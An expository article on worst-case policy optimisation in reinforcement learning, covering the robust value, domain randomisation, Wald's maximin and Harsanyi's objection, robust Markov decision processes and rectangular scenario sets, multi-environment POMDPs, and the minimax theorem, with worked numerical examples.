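# Worst-case policy optimisation over scenario sets: min-max training with approximate adversaries

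## Policies, scenarios and the robust value

Worst-case policy optimisation trains an automated decision rule when nobody knows exactly which environment the rule will work in. The designer specifies a set of possible environments and looks for the rule whose worst performance across the set is as good as possible. The approach combines reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, with an old idea from statistics, ranking options by their worst outcomes. Much of the work concerns robots, because engineers train them in simulation and no simulation matches the real machine exactly. Training in that setting more commonly aims for good average performance, which can lead to very different behaviour.

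### Training a policy in a simulator

A robot arm learning to push a box to a mark on the floor can practise in a simulator, a program that computes how the arm and box would move, because thousands of real pushes would be slow and would wear out the hardware. At each time step, the controller receives the current state (joint angles, speeds and the position of the box) and returns an action (a torque for each motor). The policy, π, is the rule that turns states into actions. It is often a neural network, with θ denoting its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. A policy can also assign probabilities to several actions and draw one at random.

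An episode is one run from start to end. After every action the simulator gives a reward, a number defined by the designer, which might increase as the box gets closer to the mark. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards contribute less. With discounting, the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.99, a reward at step 100 is multiplied by about 0.37. The same policy gets different returns in different episodes because the starting positions and the policy's own random draws vary. The expected return, which is the mean over a very large number of episodes, is what matters for training.

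Policy-gradient methods raise that mean in small steps. The learning algorithm runs a batch of episodes, estimates how the expected return would change if each parameter moved slightly (the gradient), and shifts all the parameters a short way uphill. In symbols, θ becomes θ + α∇J(θ), where J is the expected return and α the step size. The estimate requires no formula for the physics. The simplest version makes the actions of better-than-usual episodes more probable and those of worse-than-usual episodes less probable; over many episodes the effects of luck tend to cancel. Other versions train a second network, a critic, to predict the return that follows a given action in a given state, and use the critic's slope instead of raw returns. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) adapts a method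 of that kind to worst-case training.

### Scenarios and average return

The simulator needs values for the mass of the box and the friction of the floor, but often nobody has measured either. A scenario, ω, is one complete specification of such values, for example a 2 kg box on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4. The scenario set, Ω, contains all the scenarios against which the designer wants protection, and J(π, ω) is the expected return of policy π in scenario ω. Tanabe and colleagues assume that the real environment matches some member of Ω, but that the designer doesn't know which. They give two situations where this is plausible. Mass-produced robot arms differ slightly because of manufacturing errors, and a single arm changes as it ages, though hardly at all within one short episode.

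Scenarios can differ in more than physics. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) study one-step decisions, like a doctor's choice of dose, with data from different hospitals as an example of different environments. They judge a policy by its worst performance over all environments, including ones for which the learner has no data. Scenarios can also include other drivers' behaviour and the reward function.

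The usual way to prepare a robot for an unknown mass is domain randomisation. The simulator draws a random scenario at the start of each training episode, and the algorithm uses that episode to update the policy. For a robot hand that manipulates objects, *GOTT* (2026) lists object masses from half to three times the nominal value and friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.5, drawn uniformly at every reset. *ODYSSEY* (2025) trained a four-legged robot with friction between 0.4 and 2.0, and also varied the mass at the end of its arm to prepare it for different payloads.

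This procedure maximises the average return, the mean of J(π, ω) over the distribution from which the simulator draws ω. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wider distribution covers larger errors in the simulator but makes learning harder and may produce more conservative policies. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, treats this as a tradeoff between robustness and precision. In the box example, a policy with no advance information about the box's weight has to push in a way that is tolerable for both a light box and a heavy one.

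A policy trained on a wide distribution of scenarios can still fail in some of them. Suppose one policy earns 100 in 95 per cent of scenarios and 0 in the rest, while another earns 90 everywhere. The first has the higher average, 95 against 90, so domain randomisation will favour it. If a failure means dropping a box on somebody's foot, the designer may well prefer the second.

### The definition and a worked example

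The robust value of a policy is its lowest expected return across the scenario set:

R(π) = min over ω in Ω of J(π, ω).

Worst-case policy optimisation means finding the policy with the highest R(π), a maximum of a minimum. If Ω is infinite, a lowest value need not exist, but Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that it does for any closed and bounded set of models of how the environment moves from state to state. "Worst" refers only to the scenario, and J is still an average over episodes within it, so a policy with a high robust value can have a bad episode by chance. Methods that train on the worst episodes use a different measure, the tail average.

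A problem with one decision and two scenarios is enough to show how the robust value behaves. The policy takes action 1 with probability θ and action 2 otherwise. In scenario A, action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays nothing. In scenario B, action 1 pays nothing and action 2 pays 6. The expected returns are therefore

J_A = 10θ and J_B = 6(1 − θ).

| θ | Return in A | Return in B | Average (equal weights) | Robust value |
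|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

With equal weights, the average return is 3 + 2θ. Its slope is always 2, so a policy-gradient method that samples A and B equally often will increase θ until it reaches 1. The resulting policy always takes action 1 and earns 5 on average but 0 in B. The robust value is the smaller of 10θ and 6(1 − θ). The first rises with θ and the second falls, so the smaller is highest when they are equal. This happens at θ = 0.375, where the policy earns 3.75 in both scenarios.

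Neither action alone does better than 0 in its bad scenario, and only a mixture has a worst-case value above 0. Grand-Clément gives a similar example in which two possible models of the environment swap the consequences of two actions. Among policies that always use the same probabilities in the same state, the best one in that example chooses each action with probability one half.

Trained robots show the same divergence. Tanabe and colleagues compared their worst-case method with domain randomisation on a simulated four-legged robot with two uncertain parameters. Domain randomisation reached an average return of about 6,320, but only 1,640 in the worst scenario on their test grid. The worst-case method lowered the average by about 14 per cent, to 5,440, but raised the worst return to 4,130. On a small hopping robot with a narrower scenario set, however, domain randomisation also had the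 higher worst-case return, 3,420 against 2,880. Optimising for the robust value therefore does not guarantee reaching it, and Tanabe and colleagues suspect that worst-case optimisation is less stable than domain randomisation.

Adding a scenario to Ω can lower the robust value or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, since a minimum over more numbers is never higher. If we add a scenario C to the example in which both actions yield 8, the robust values stay the same. If both yield 2 in C, no policy can have a robust value above 2, and every θ between 0.2 and about 0.67 reaches it. The robust value then no longer distinguishes between these policies, even though they perform quite differently in A and B. For the same reason, searching only part of Ω gives, apart from sampling noise, a figure at least as high as the true robust value.

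The robust value also does not depend on how likely each scenario is. Even if A occurs in 99 episodes out of 100, θ = 0.375 is still the policy with the highest robust value.

The definition also assumes that returns in different scenarios are on comparable scales. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 10 to every episode in scenario B, whatever the robot does. The bonus gives no reason to prefer either action, and the policy with the best average is still θ = 1. But J_B is now 16 − 6θ, which is at least J_A for every θ from 0 to 1. Scenario A is then the worst case for every policy (tied with B at θ = 1), and the robust optimum moves from 0.375 to 1. Adding the same constant to all scenarios, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, would not have changed the robust optimum. Shifts that differ between scenarios can change it, and they are common. For example, a heavy box may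 allow less reward than a light one, however good the policy. Regret, which compares a policy with the best that any policy could do in the same scenario, is one attempt to correct for this.

### Where the idea came from

The principle of making the largest error as small as possible is older than decision theory. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich traces it to the eighteenth century, when Johann Heinrich Lambert stated it for land surveying and admitted that he had no general way of applying it. Its modern form comes from Abraham Wald, who from 1939 treated statistics as a problem of choosing decision rules under uncertainty. Opinions differ on how much the principle owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper, according to a University of St Andrews biography of Wald.

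The minimax rule in Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) minimises the maximum risk, where risk is expected loss plus the cost of gathering data. With payoffs in place of losses, the rule becomes "maximin", which chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. Decision theorists call a policy's robust value its security level. Wald also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax rule is the best rule on average for one particular distribution over the possible states of the world, called the least favourable distribution.

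Control engineers approached the worst case by asking how far a system's parameters can drift from their nominal values before the system breaks its requirements. This distance is the system's radius of stability, and Sniedovich shows that finding it is a maximin problem. Models of this sort date from around 1960 and became popular in control theory in the 1980s. Robust control also produced the scenario approach, which replaces a continuum of possible systems with a random sample. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) describes that approach as a predecessor of domain randomisation. The scenario approach fixes its sample at the outset, whereas domain randomisation samples again for each episode.

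Work on sequential decisions followed. A Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, a set of plausible probability tables replaces the single table, and the goal is to find the policy with the best worst-case return. Grand-Clément dates robust Markov decision processes to 1973 and their growth into an active field to the mid-2000s. Researchers in the field commonly describe the minimisation as the move of an opponent, called "Nature" or the adversary, who sees the policy and then picks the table that gives it the lowest return.

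### Should probabilities count for nothing?

In many statistical problems, a prior distribution over the possible states either does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter. Wald thought minimax was, in general, a reasonable solution in such cases. Domain randomisation often faces the same difficulty. A uniform range for the mass of a box is convenient for the designer, but it need not reflect the masses of the boxes the robot will meet.

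Assuming the wrong distribution can lead a designer to choose a worse policy. In the two-scenario example, θ = 1 has the best average if A's probability is above 0.375, and θ = 0 does if it is below. Suppose the designer estimates 0.4 but the true probability is 0.3. The designer chooses θ = 1, which earns 3 on average, while θ = 0 would have earned 4.2. The robust policy earns 3.75 whatever the probability is. Someone who knows which side of 0.375 the true probability is on can always do better, but the robust policy does not depend on an estimate.

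The classic objection to maximin comes from the economist John Harsanyi, replying to the philosopher John Rawls's use of the rule in a theory of justice. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argued that the rule leads to absurd decisions. In his example, a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin selects the dull job, however safe the flight and however strong the preference for Chicago. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but only where they are nearly the same as those reached by maximising expected utility.

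Sniedovich makes the point with a table of four options and ten scenarios. One option yields 3 in every scenario. The other three average about 450 but yield 0, 1 or 2 in their worst scenarios, so maximin picks the first. Sniedovich does not conclude that the rule is irrational. One can regard the lost payoff as an insurance premium against the worst case, which is worthwhile or not depending on how much harm the worst case would do. But in the Chicago example that harm is as great as it could be and people still fly, so the decision must also depend on some view of how likely the worst case is.

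In practice, designers bring that view in when they choose Ω. Leaving out a scenario has the same effect on the robust value as declaring it impossible, while including it exposes every policy to it in full. A designer who omits an oil-covered floor has therefore made a crude judgement of probability. Data can make this judgement more exact. Grand-Clément describes sets built from confidence intervals around observed transition frequencies. If such a set contains the true model with a probability of at least 95 per cent, then with at least that probability the best policy's true expected return is no lower than its robust value. Harsanyi's objection is therefore strongest against sets that contain everything conceivable, and much weaker against a set of masses and frictions that the robot may plausibly meet.

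### Why exact optimisation is usually out of reach

The two-scenario problem can be solved with a line of algebra. There is no formula for J(π, ω) in the problem of the arm and its box, so the only way to learn its value is to run episodes.

Noise alone means that this takes many episodes. At θ = 0.375 in scenario A, each episode returns either 10 or 0, with a true mean of 3.75, and the mean of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 0.9. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes more than 2,300 episodes for one policy in one scenario.

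The total number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of scenarios. To estimate the robust value of a finished policy, Tanabe and colleagues placed ten evenly spaced values along each uncertain parameter and ran 30 episodes at every grid point. One parameter required 300 episodes, two required 3,000 and three required 30,000. *GOTT* lists ten randomised quantities, and an equally fine grid over all ten would contain ten billion scenarios. The true worst case might still lie between grid points.

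Instead of trying every point in Ω, a search can follow the gradient of the return downhill. It may stop at a local minimum that is not the worst case, because the return of a neural-network policy can have several local minima across the scenario set. For example, the robot may fail both with heavy boxes on smooth floors and with light boxes on rough ones, and a search that starts near one of these minima will not find the other. For some families of scenario sets, finding the worst case is provably hard even for a fixed policy.

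The discussion so far concerns a single policy, but training produces many, and the worst scenario for one may not be the worst for the next. At θ = 0.3 the worst scenario is A, with a return of 3 against 4.2 in B. At θ = 0.4 it is B, with 3.6 against 4 in A. In a large set, a similarly small change in the policy could make any other scenario the worst. Tanabe and colleagues trained for between 2 million and 5 million simulated time steps and updated the policy throughout. With three uncertain parameters, repeating their 30,000-episode check after just 10,000 of those updates would take 300 million episodes. Practical methods therefore use an approximate adversary, which runs a limited search for a bad scenario and may miss the worst one.

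## Whether the scenario stays fixed during an episode

So far the adversary has picked the box's mass and friction coefficient once per episode, before the arm starts, and both stay fixed until the episode ends. Much of the theory lets the adversary pick again at every time step. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, call the fixed version the static model and the changing version the dynamic model. In their view, practical problems are usually static, yet most deep-learning methods for robust control use the dynamic model, which is easier to solve.

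Whether the scenario should stay fixed during an episode depends on whether the uncertain quantity can change in that time. A box's mass stays constant during a push, but the wind can change direction several times during a flight. Treating a fixed quantity as changeable protects the policy against events that cannot happen, and often lowers its return in those that can.

### What a policy can learn from the first outcome

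In a Markov decision process, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each scenario ω in Ω has its own table of these transition probabilities, P_ω, with one row for each pair of state and action. A fixed adversary chooses one table for the whole episode, whereas a changing adversary may take the row for each step from a different scenario's table.

The difference matters most for policies with memory. Grand-Clément's example shows why. It has three states: a start state, a good state G and a bad state B. In scenario 1, action 1 leads from the start to G and action 2 leads to B. Scenario 2 swaps these outcomes. Both G and B always lead back to the start. Leaving G gives a reward of 1, and all other transitions give 0. A policy that always reached G would earn γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74 at γ = 0.9.

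A memoryless policy (also called stationary) uses the same action probabilities every time it visits a state. The best such policy here takes each action half the time. It reaches G on half its attempts in either scenario, which guarantees γ/(2(1 − γ²)), about 2.37.

With memory, the policy has to guess only once. It tosses a coin for the first action, and the outcome reveals the scenario. If the action led to G, the policy repeats it forever, and if it led to B, the policy switches to the other action for good. The first attempt succeeds half the time and all later ones succeed, so the expected return in both scenarios is

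γ(1/2 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = γ(1/2 + γ²/(1 − γ²)),

or about 4.29. No policy can guarantee more. Whatever the probabilities of the first action, its chance of reaching G averages one half over the two scenarios.

The arm and its box offer the same opportunity, because the box's acceleration during the first push gives a good indication of its mass. In general, the best policy may need to depend on the episode's entire history. But Grand-Clément shows that a policy that uses the history for a limited number of steps and is memoryless after that can come as close to the best guarantee as desired, because discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible.

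None of this helps against an adversary that can swap the two tables at every visit to the start state, because the last outcome gives no information about the next one. The policy can do no better than toss a coin each time. If the adversary also sees the action before it chooses the table, it can send the process to B every time.

| Adversary | Policy | Best guaranteed return (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
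| None, scenario known in advance | Any | 4.74 |
| Picks one scenario for the episode | With memory | 4.29 |
| Picks one scenario for the episode | Memoryless | 2.37 |
| Picks again at each step, before the action | Any | 2.37 |
| Picks again at each step, after the action | Any | 0 |

Grand-Clément also considers a changing adversary that must choose a whole table before it learns the current state. The best policy may then have to depend on the time step. In a four-state example, a policy that changes its probabilities after the first step guarantees 5/16, compared with 3/10 for the best memoryless policy.

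### The robust Bellman equation

The standard way to solve a Markov decision process breaks a long episode into single steps. Let v(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can obtain from state s. That return consists of the next reward, r(s, a, s′), plus γ times the return from the next state. With a known table P, the best action therefore satisfies

v(s) = max over a of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

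This is the Bellman equation. There is one such equation for each state, and together they determine all the values.

To make it robust, we let v(s) be the highest return that a policy can guarantee from s, and add the adversary's choice to the single step. The policy chooses its action probabilities π(a | s), and the adversary then chooses the scenario that makes the result as low as possible:

v(s) = max over π(· | s) of min over ω in Ω of Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P_ω(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

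A policy can attain the maximum in every state at once, because its choice of action probabilities in one state doesn't limit its choice in another.

The minimum in the derivation requires an assumption about Ω, because the most damaging scenario may differ from one state to the next. For v(s) to be the worst case over Ω, a single scenario in Ω must combine the most damaging rows for all the states. A rectangular set guarantees this, because we can take the rows for different states from different scenarios and the combined table still belongs to Ω. The name comes from geometry, since in a rectangle every permitted x goes with every permitted y.

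A set built from confidence intervals around observed transition frequencies is rectangular if each state has its own intervals. A set in which one unknown friction coefficient affects many states is not rectangular, because the rows for one state restrict the coefficient and therefore the rows for the others.

Some sets are rectangular by state and action, meaning the adversary can also choose the row for each action separately. This simplifies the equation, because the worst row for an action no longer depends on how often the policy takes it. The policy can then compare the actions by their worst results and always take the best one. Grand-Clément's two-scenario set is rectangular by state, since only the start state is uncertain, but not by state and action, because its two actions always lead to opposite places.

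### Robust value iteration, step by step

Robust value iteration solves the equation by repeated substitution. It starts with a guess, usually v(s) = 0 for every state. In each sweep, it substitutes the current values into the right-hand side, solves the small max-min problem for every state, and replaces the old values with the results.

In the two-scenario example with γ = 0.9, the first sweep gives G a value of 1 and leaves the other two states at 0. In the second sweep, with G worth 1 and B worth 0, the policy's best worst-case choice is a coin toss, so the start state rises to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The third sweep uses this value to raise G and B to about 1.41 and 0.41, and the fourth raises the start state to about 0.81. The values then climb towards 2.37 for the start state, 3.13 for G and 2.13 for B.

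Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. If a sweep changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), all the values are within ε of the solution. By Grand-Clément's bound, this example needs at most 70 sweeps to reach an accuracy of 0.01.

The equation gives 2.37 for the start state, which is the best guarantee a memoryless policy can achieve, whereas a policy with memory can guarantee 4.29. The equation assigns a single value to each state, so that value cannot depend on what earlier outcomes have revealed.

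Convergence is no evidence that the result is correct. Grand-Clément points out that the equation has exactly one solution for any closed and bounded set of tables, rectangular or not, and that the sweeps will converge to it. If the set is not rectangular, that solution may be lower than what a policy can guarantee. For a convex set (one that contains every mixture of its members), the equation gives the correct value for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is rectangular.

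### When the fixed and changing models agree

If the policy is memoryless and the scenario set is rectangular, letting the scenario change during an episode does not make the worst case any worse. A memoryless policy behaves the same way each time it visits a state, so the same row does the most damage at every visit. Because the set is rectangular, the adversary can combine the most damaging rows into a single scenario and do just as much damage by keeping it for the whole episode.

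This holds for an adversary that sees the current state but not the action. If the set is rectangular by state and action, seeing the action gives the adversary no further advantage.

Zouitine and colleagues rely on this agreement for IWOCS, a method that collects fixed scenarios one at a time. They say that M3DDPG, a method for several interacting agents, and the method of Tanabe and colleagues both solve the problem in which the scenario can change during an episode, although the parameters in Tanabe's method hardly vary within an episode. This mismatch is harmless if both conditions hold, but with memory the two models can give values as far apart as 4.29 and 2.37.

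Grand-Clément proves that if a rectangular set is also closed, bounded and convex, some memoryless policy guarantees as much as any policy with memory, even against a fixed adversary. We can see why by adding the scenarios that lie between the two in the example. In one of them, both actions lead to G with probability one half, so nothing the policy observes can help it and every policy earns 2.37. Designers who add intermediate scenarios only for mathematical convenience may therefore lose much of what a policy could have guaranteed on the original list.

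### Why a list of simulators is rarely rectangular

Many designers have only a few simulators, with no confidence intervals or convex set. Suppose one simulates a light box and another a heavy box. A rectangular set containing both must also contain a box that is heavy while the arm tries to start it and light while the arm tries to stop it, which neither simulator models. If two simulators differ in 20 states, the smallest rectangular set containing both has 2²⁰ members, more than a million, and all but two of them match neither simulator.

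*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) describes finite lists of scenarios as inherently non-rectangular. Some lists are exceptions, such as Grand-Clément's, whose two scenarios differ in only one state. But a change in mass or friction usually affects the arm's movement in almost every state.

A designer can still apply the robust Bellman equation to a list of scenarios. The equation covers all the artificial combinations as well as the real scenarios, so the value it yields is a valid but overly cautious guarantee for the list.

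Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows the effect in episodes with a single decision. Half the episodes begin in state L and half in state R. In L, the best action has a reward of 1 in scenario 1 and 0 in scenario 2. In R, the policy can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with a reward of −1 in scenario 1 and +1 in scenario 2. The robust Bellman equation takes the worst case separately for each state, which is scenario 2 for L and scenario 1 for the gamble in R. Its solution is therefore to play safe in R, with a guaranteed return of 0.

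But no scenario is bad in both states. A policy that gambles in R half the time has an average return of 1/4 in both scenarios. In scenario 1 it earns 1 in L and loses 1/2 on average in R, and in scenario 2 it earns nothing in L and gains 1/2 on average in R. The cautious policy earns nothing in scenario 2 because it doesn't gamble in R.

The best behaviour in R also depends on where else the episode might have started. If every episode began in R, playing safe would be best, because the gains in L would no longer offset the losses. But with rectangular convex sets, one policy is best for all starting distributions.

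The error can be much larger over a long episode. Grand-Clément describes a process with two states and only one action, which pays 1 whenever the process stays in the same state. Scenario 1 sends the process to state 1 from anywhere, and scenario 2 sends it to state 2. Under either fixed scenario the process soon settles in one state. With γ = 0.9 and a start in state 1, the return is 10 under scenario 1 and 9 under scenario 2. An adversary that alternates between the scenarios keeps the process moving and reduces the return to 0. A rectangular version of the list gives the same result without any switching, because it contains a table that always moves the process to the other state. If the policy could refuse to play and receive a guaranteed return of 1, optimising against the rectangular set would make it refuse, and its return would be at least 8 lower than if it had played in either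 real scenario.

### How hard the fixed problem is

Without the rectangular assumption, finding the worst case can be difficult even if the policy never changes. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network of one-way streets has a round trip that passes through every junction exactly once. This problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm solves it for all networks in a time that grows only polynomially with their size.

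The proof turns each of the n junctions into a state. A traveller starts at home, and each visit home, including the start, gives a reward of 1. The policy has only one action. The adversary chooses the probability that the traveller takes each street, and tries to keep the traveller away from home.

The probabilities on the streets into each junction must add up to 1, as must those on the streets out of it. This links the states, because raising the probability on one street into a junction leaves less for the other streets into it. The permitted tables form a convex set, but the link keeps it from being rectangular.

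Under this restriction, the average time between visits home is at most n steps. Variation in trip length only raises the expected return, because with discounting, getting home early adds more than getting home equally late takes away. The expected return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), with equality only if every trip takes exactly n steps. Only a Hamiltonian cycle achieves this, because every permitted table is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if any of these had a shorter loop through home, the traveller would sometimes get back early.

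For four junctions and γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 2.91. Determining whether the worst-case return is at or below this threshold also determines whether the round trip exists. A fast method for all convex scenario sets would therefore also solve the round-trip problem quickly, and no fast method for that problem is known.

A short list of scenarios doesn't pose this difficulty. We can evaluate a memoryless policy on ten known tables by solving one system of linear equations for each table and taking the lowest return. If we have simulators instead, we estimate each return by running a batch of episodes.

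Grand-Clément reports that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, even for two transition tables. Robust value iteration keeps one number for each state, but with two scenarios, each way of continuing from a state has two returns, one for each scenario. A continuation with a poor return in scenario 1 may still be useful if the policy earns enough in that scenario elsewhere. An exact method therefore has to keep many pairs of returns, and their number can grow rapidly with the length of the episode.

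### Several environments with partial observation

A multi-environment MDP is a finite list of Markov decision processes, one of which holds for the whole episode. The policy observes the state but not which environment it is in. In many applications it does not observe the full state either. For example, a camera may show where a box is but not how fast it is sliding. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) gives the policy an observation in place of the state. A multi-environment POMDP combines the two models, and two papers from 2025 and 2026 report exact results and algorithms for it.

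Bovy and colleagues motivate the model with the example of protecting an endangered bird species. Several experts disagree about how the population responds to conservation measures, and nobody has good grounds for weighting one expert above another. The planner therefore seeks a single policy with the best worst-case return over all the experts' models.

Any problem in which the environment stays fixed during an episode is provably equivalent to one POMDP with an unknown starting state. The construction makes a separate copy of the states for every environment. The adversary chooses the copy in which the episode begins, the policy cannot observe this choice, and the process never leaves that copy. All the transition probabilities are then known, and only the starting state is uncertain.

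Existing POMDP methods therefore apply. A deterministic plan, which specifies an action for every sequence of observations, has one expected return for each possible start. Given a collection of plans, a linear program (a standard optimisation problem with fast solvers) finds the random mixture of them with the highest worst-case return. A companion linear program finds the starting distribution that is worst for the policy.

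The AB-HSVI algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the achievable return. It finds the worst starting distribution for the current plans, searches for better plans from that distribution, and repeats until the bounds nearly meet.

Bovy and colleagues limited the algorithm to an hour per problem. On a bird problem with three states, three actions and three experts, it took 58 seconds when the experts disagreed about transitions, 85 seconds when they disagreed about observations, and 2,039 seconds when they disagreed about both. With four states, none of the three versions converged within the hour. Factors other than problem size also affected the running time. Of 100 random three-state problems with disagreement about transitions, 65 took less than 30 seconds each.

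In a second test by Bovy and colleagues, a robot searched a grid for the good rock. On a three-by-three grid with two environments, solving the robust problem took about 2 times as long as solving the environments one by one. It took 18 times as long with three environments and 65 times as long with four. But the robust policy did far better in its worst environment than a policy optimised for the wrong environment.

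In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) show that when the number of steps is fixed in advance, deciding whether some policy can guarantee a given return is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. The same problem for a POMDP with a single environment is in the same class, so letting an adversary choose the environment from a finite list does not raise the complexity class. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can compute the exact value in all cases, even for one environment.

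Brice and colleagues also prove that with n environments, some mixture of at most n deterministic policies achieves the best worst-case return. Each deterministic policy corresponds to a point whose n coordinates are its returns in the n environments, and a random mixture corresponds to a weighted average of these points. In Grand-Clément's three-state example, two policies suffice, one that tries action 1 first and one that tries action 2 first. Both then adapt to what happens.

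The policies in the mixture need not be best in any single environment. Brice and colleagues give an example with two environments and four actions. Mixing the best action for each environment guarantees 0.5, while mixing the other two actions, neither of which is best in either environment, guarantees 0.75. Training one specialist per scenario and choosing among them at random can therefore miss the best robust policy.

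Their practical algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each situation the policy could be in, it stores the achievable combinations of returns, one return per environment, and discards any combination that another one matches or beats in all environments. On one two-step robot-navigation problem, it took 0.02 seconds, compared with 304 seconds for the algorithm of Bovy and colleagues. The largest problem it solved had 574 states, 35 environments and five steps, and took 13 minutes.

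The number of steps affected the running time more than the number of states or environments did. The longest problem Brice and colleagues solved had seven steps, far too few for most control tasks. For larger problems, Bovy and colleagues suggest policy-gradient methods, which other researchers have applied to POMDPs with a hidden model.

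## The game between the policy and the adversary

Exact algorithms for a fixed list of scenarios work only for small problems. Methods for larger ones usually train the policy and the adversary against each other. They adjust the policy to raise its return in the current scenarios, then change the scenarios to lower that return. This makes training a zero-sum game. Game theory gives conditions under which such a game has a stable outcome, but training may not reach that outcome even when the conditions hold.

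### Who moves first

In the robust value, the policy commits first and the adversary then picks the worst scenario for it. The best guarantee under this order is the max-min value, max over π of min over ω of J(π, ω). If the adversary instead commits to a scenario first and the policy adapts to it, this gives the min-max value, min over ω of max over π of J(π, ω).

Max-min never exceeds min-max. For any policy π and any scenario ω,

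min over ω′ of J(π, ω′) ≤ J(π, ω) ≤ max over π′ of J(π′, ω).

The first inequality holds because a policy's lowest return is at most its return in ω. The second holds because no policy has a higher return in ω than the best policy for ω. Since the left end depends only on π and the right end only on ω, we can maximise the left end over π, which gives the max-min value, and minimise the right end over ω, which gives the min-max value.

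In the two-scenario example, the policy's return is 10θ in A and 6(1 − θ) in B. A policy that always takes the same action guarantees a return of 0, while the best mix, θ = 0.375, guarantees 3.75. If the adversary must commit to a single scenario first, the policy can earn 10 in A or 6 in B, so the adversary chooses B and the policy earns 6.

The gap closes if the adversary may mix. Suppose it commits to drawing A with probability q and B otherwise, and the policy knows q but not the result of the draw. The average return is

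10qθ + 6(1 − q)(1 − θ) = 6(1 − q) + (16q − 6)θ.

As before, the best reply is θ = 1 if q is above 0.375, which earns 10q, and θ = 0 if q is below 0.375, which earns 6(1 − q). Both payoffs are more than 3.75, which is the most the policy can earn at q = 0.375.

| First to commit | Permitted choices | Resulting return |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | One action | 0 |
| Policy | A mix of actions | 3.75 |
| Adversary | A mix of scenarios | 3.75 |
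| Adversary | One scenario | 6 |

If the adversary moves second, letting it randomise over scenarios does not change the robust value of any policy, because an average of several returns is never below the lowest of them.

A saddle point is a pair (π\*, q\*) from which neither side gains by changing alone:

J(π, q\*) ≤ J(π\*, q\*) ≤ J(π\*, q) for every policy π and every mix q.

Here the saddle point is θ = 0.375 and q = 0.375. The two are equal because each action yields nothing in its bad scenario. Grand-Clément proves for robust Markov decision processes that a saddle point exists exactly when max-min equals min-max. In that case, any policy with the best guarantee forms a saddle point with any adversary choice that attains the min-max value.

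### Why the hardest mix does not single out the robust policy

At the hardest mix, q = 0.375, the slope 16q − 6 is zero, so every θ has a return of 3.75. A policy that always takes action 1 does as well on this mix as the robust policy, even though its return in B is 0. The expected policy gradient is also zero, so training on this mix leaves θ where it started, apart from noise.

A slightly wrong mix gives a worse result. Training moves θ to 1 when q = 0.38 and to 0 when q = 0.37, and the robust value is 0 in both cases.

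Training on a fixed mix of scenarios is domain randomisation with that mix as the distribution. A designer could therefore find the hardest distribution, train on it to convergence, and still end up with a fragile policy. This is consistent with Wald's result about the least favourable distribution, because other rules can match the minimax rule's average performance on that distribution while doing much worse in their worst case.

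Such ties arise whenever the robust policy has to randomise. If one of the actions it mixes did better than another against the hardest mix, dropping the worse action would improve the policy's result, so the pair would not be a saddle point. Grand-Clément makes a similar point about transition tables. A Markov decision process with a known table always has a deterministic optimal policy. If the robust policy is randomised, the adversary's table at the saddle point must therefore have both a randomised and a deterministic optimal policy, and standard training on that table may return the deterministic one.

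### When the minimax theorem applies

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that max-min equals min-max for any finite table of returns, provided both sides can mix. A later generalisation by Maurice Sion covers continuous choices under three conditions:

- Both sets of choices are convex, so that any blend of two permitted choices is also permitted, and at least one of the sets is closed and bounded.
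- Blending two policies never gives a lower return than the worse of the two, and blending two of the adversary's choices never gives a higher return than the higher of the two.
- The return changes continuously with both choices.

Without mixing, the two-scenario example fails the first condition, because nothing lies between action 1 and action 2, or between A and B. Mixing fills these gaps and makes the return linear in both θ and q, so all three conditions hold.

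Neural-network policies usually fail the second condition. If we swap two hidden units of a network together with their connections, the new network computes the same function and so has the same return. But averaging the parameters of the two networks makes the swapped units identical, and the averaged network may have a much lower return than either of the two.

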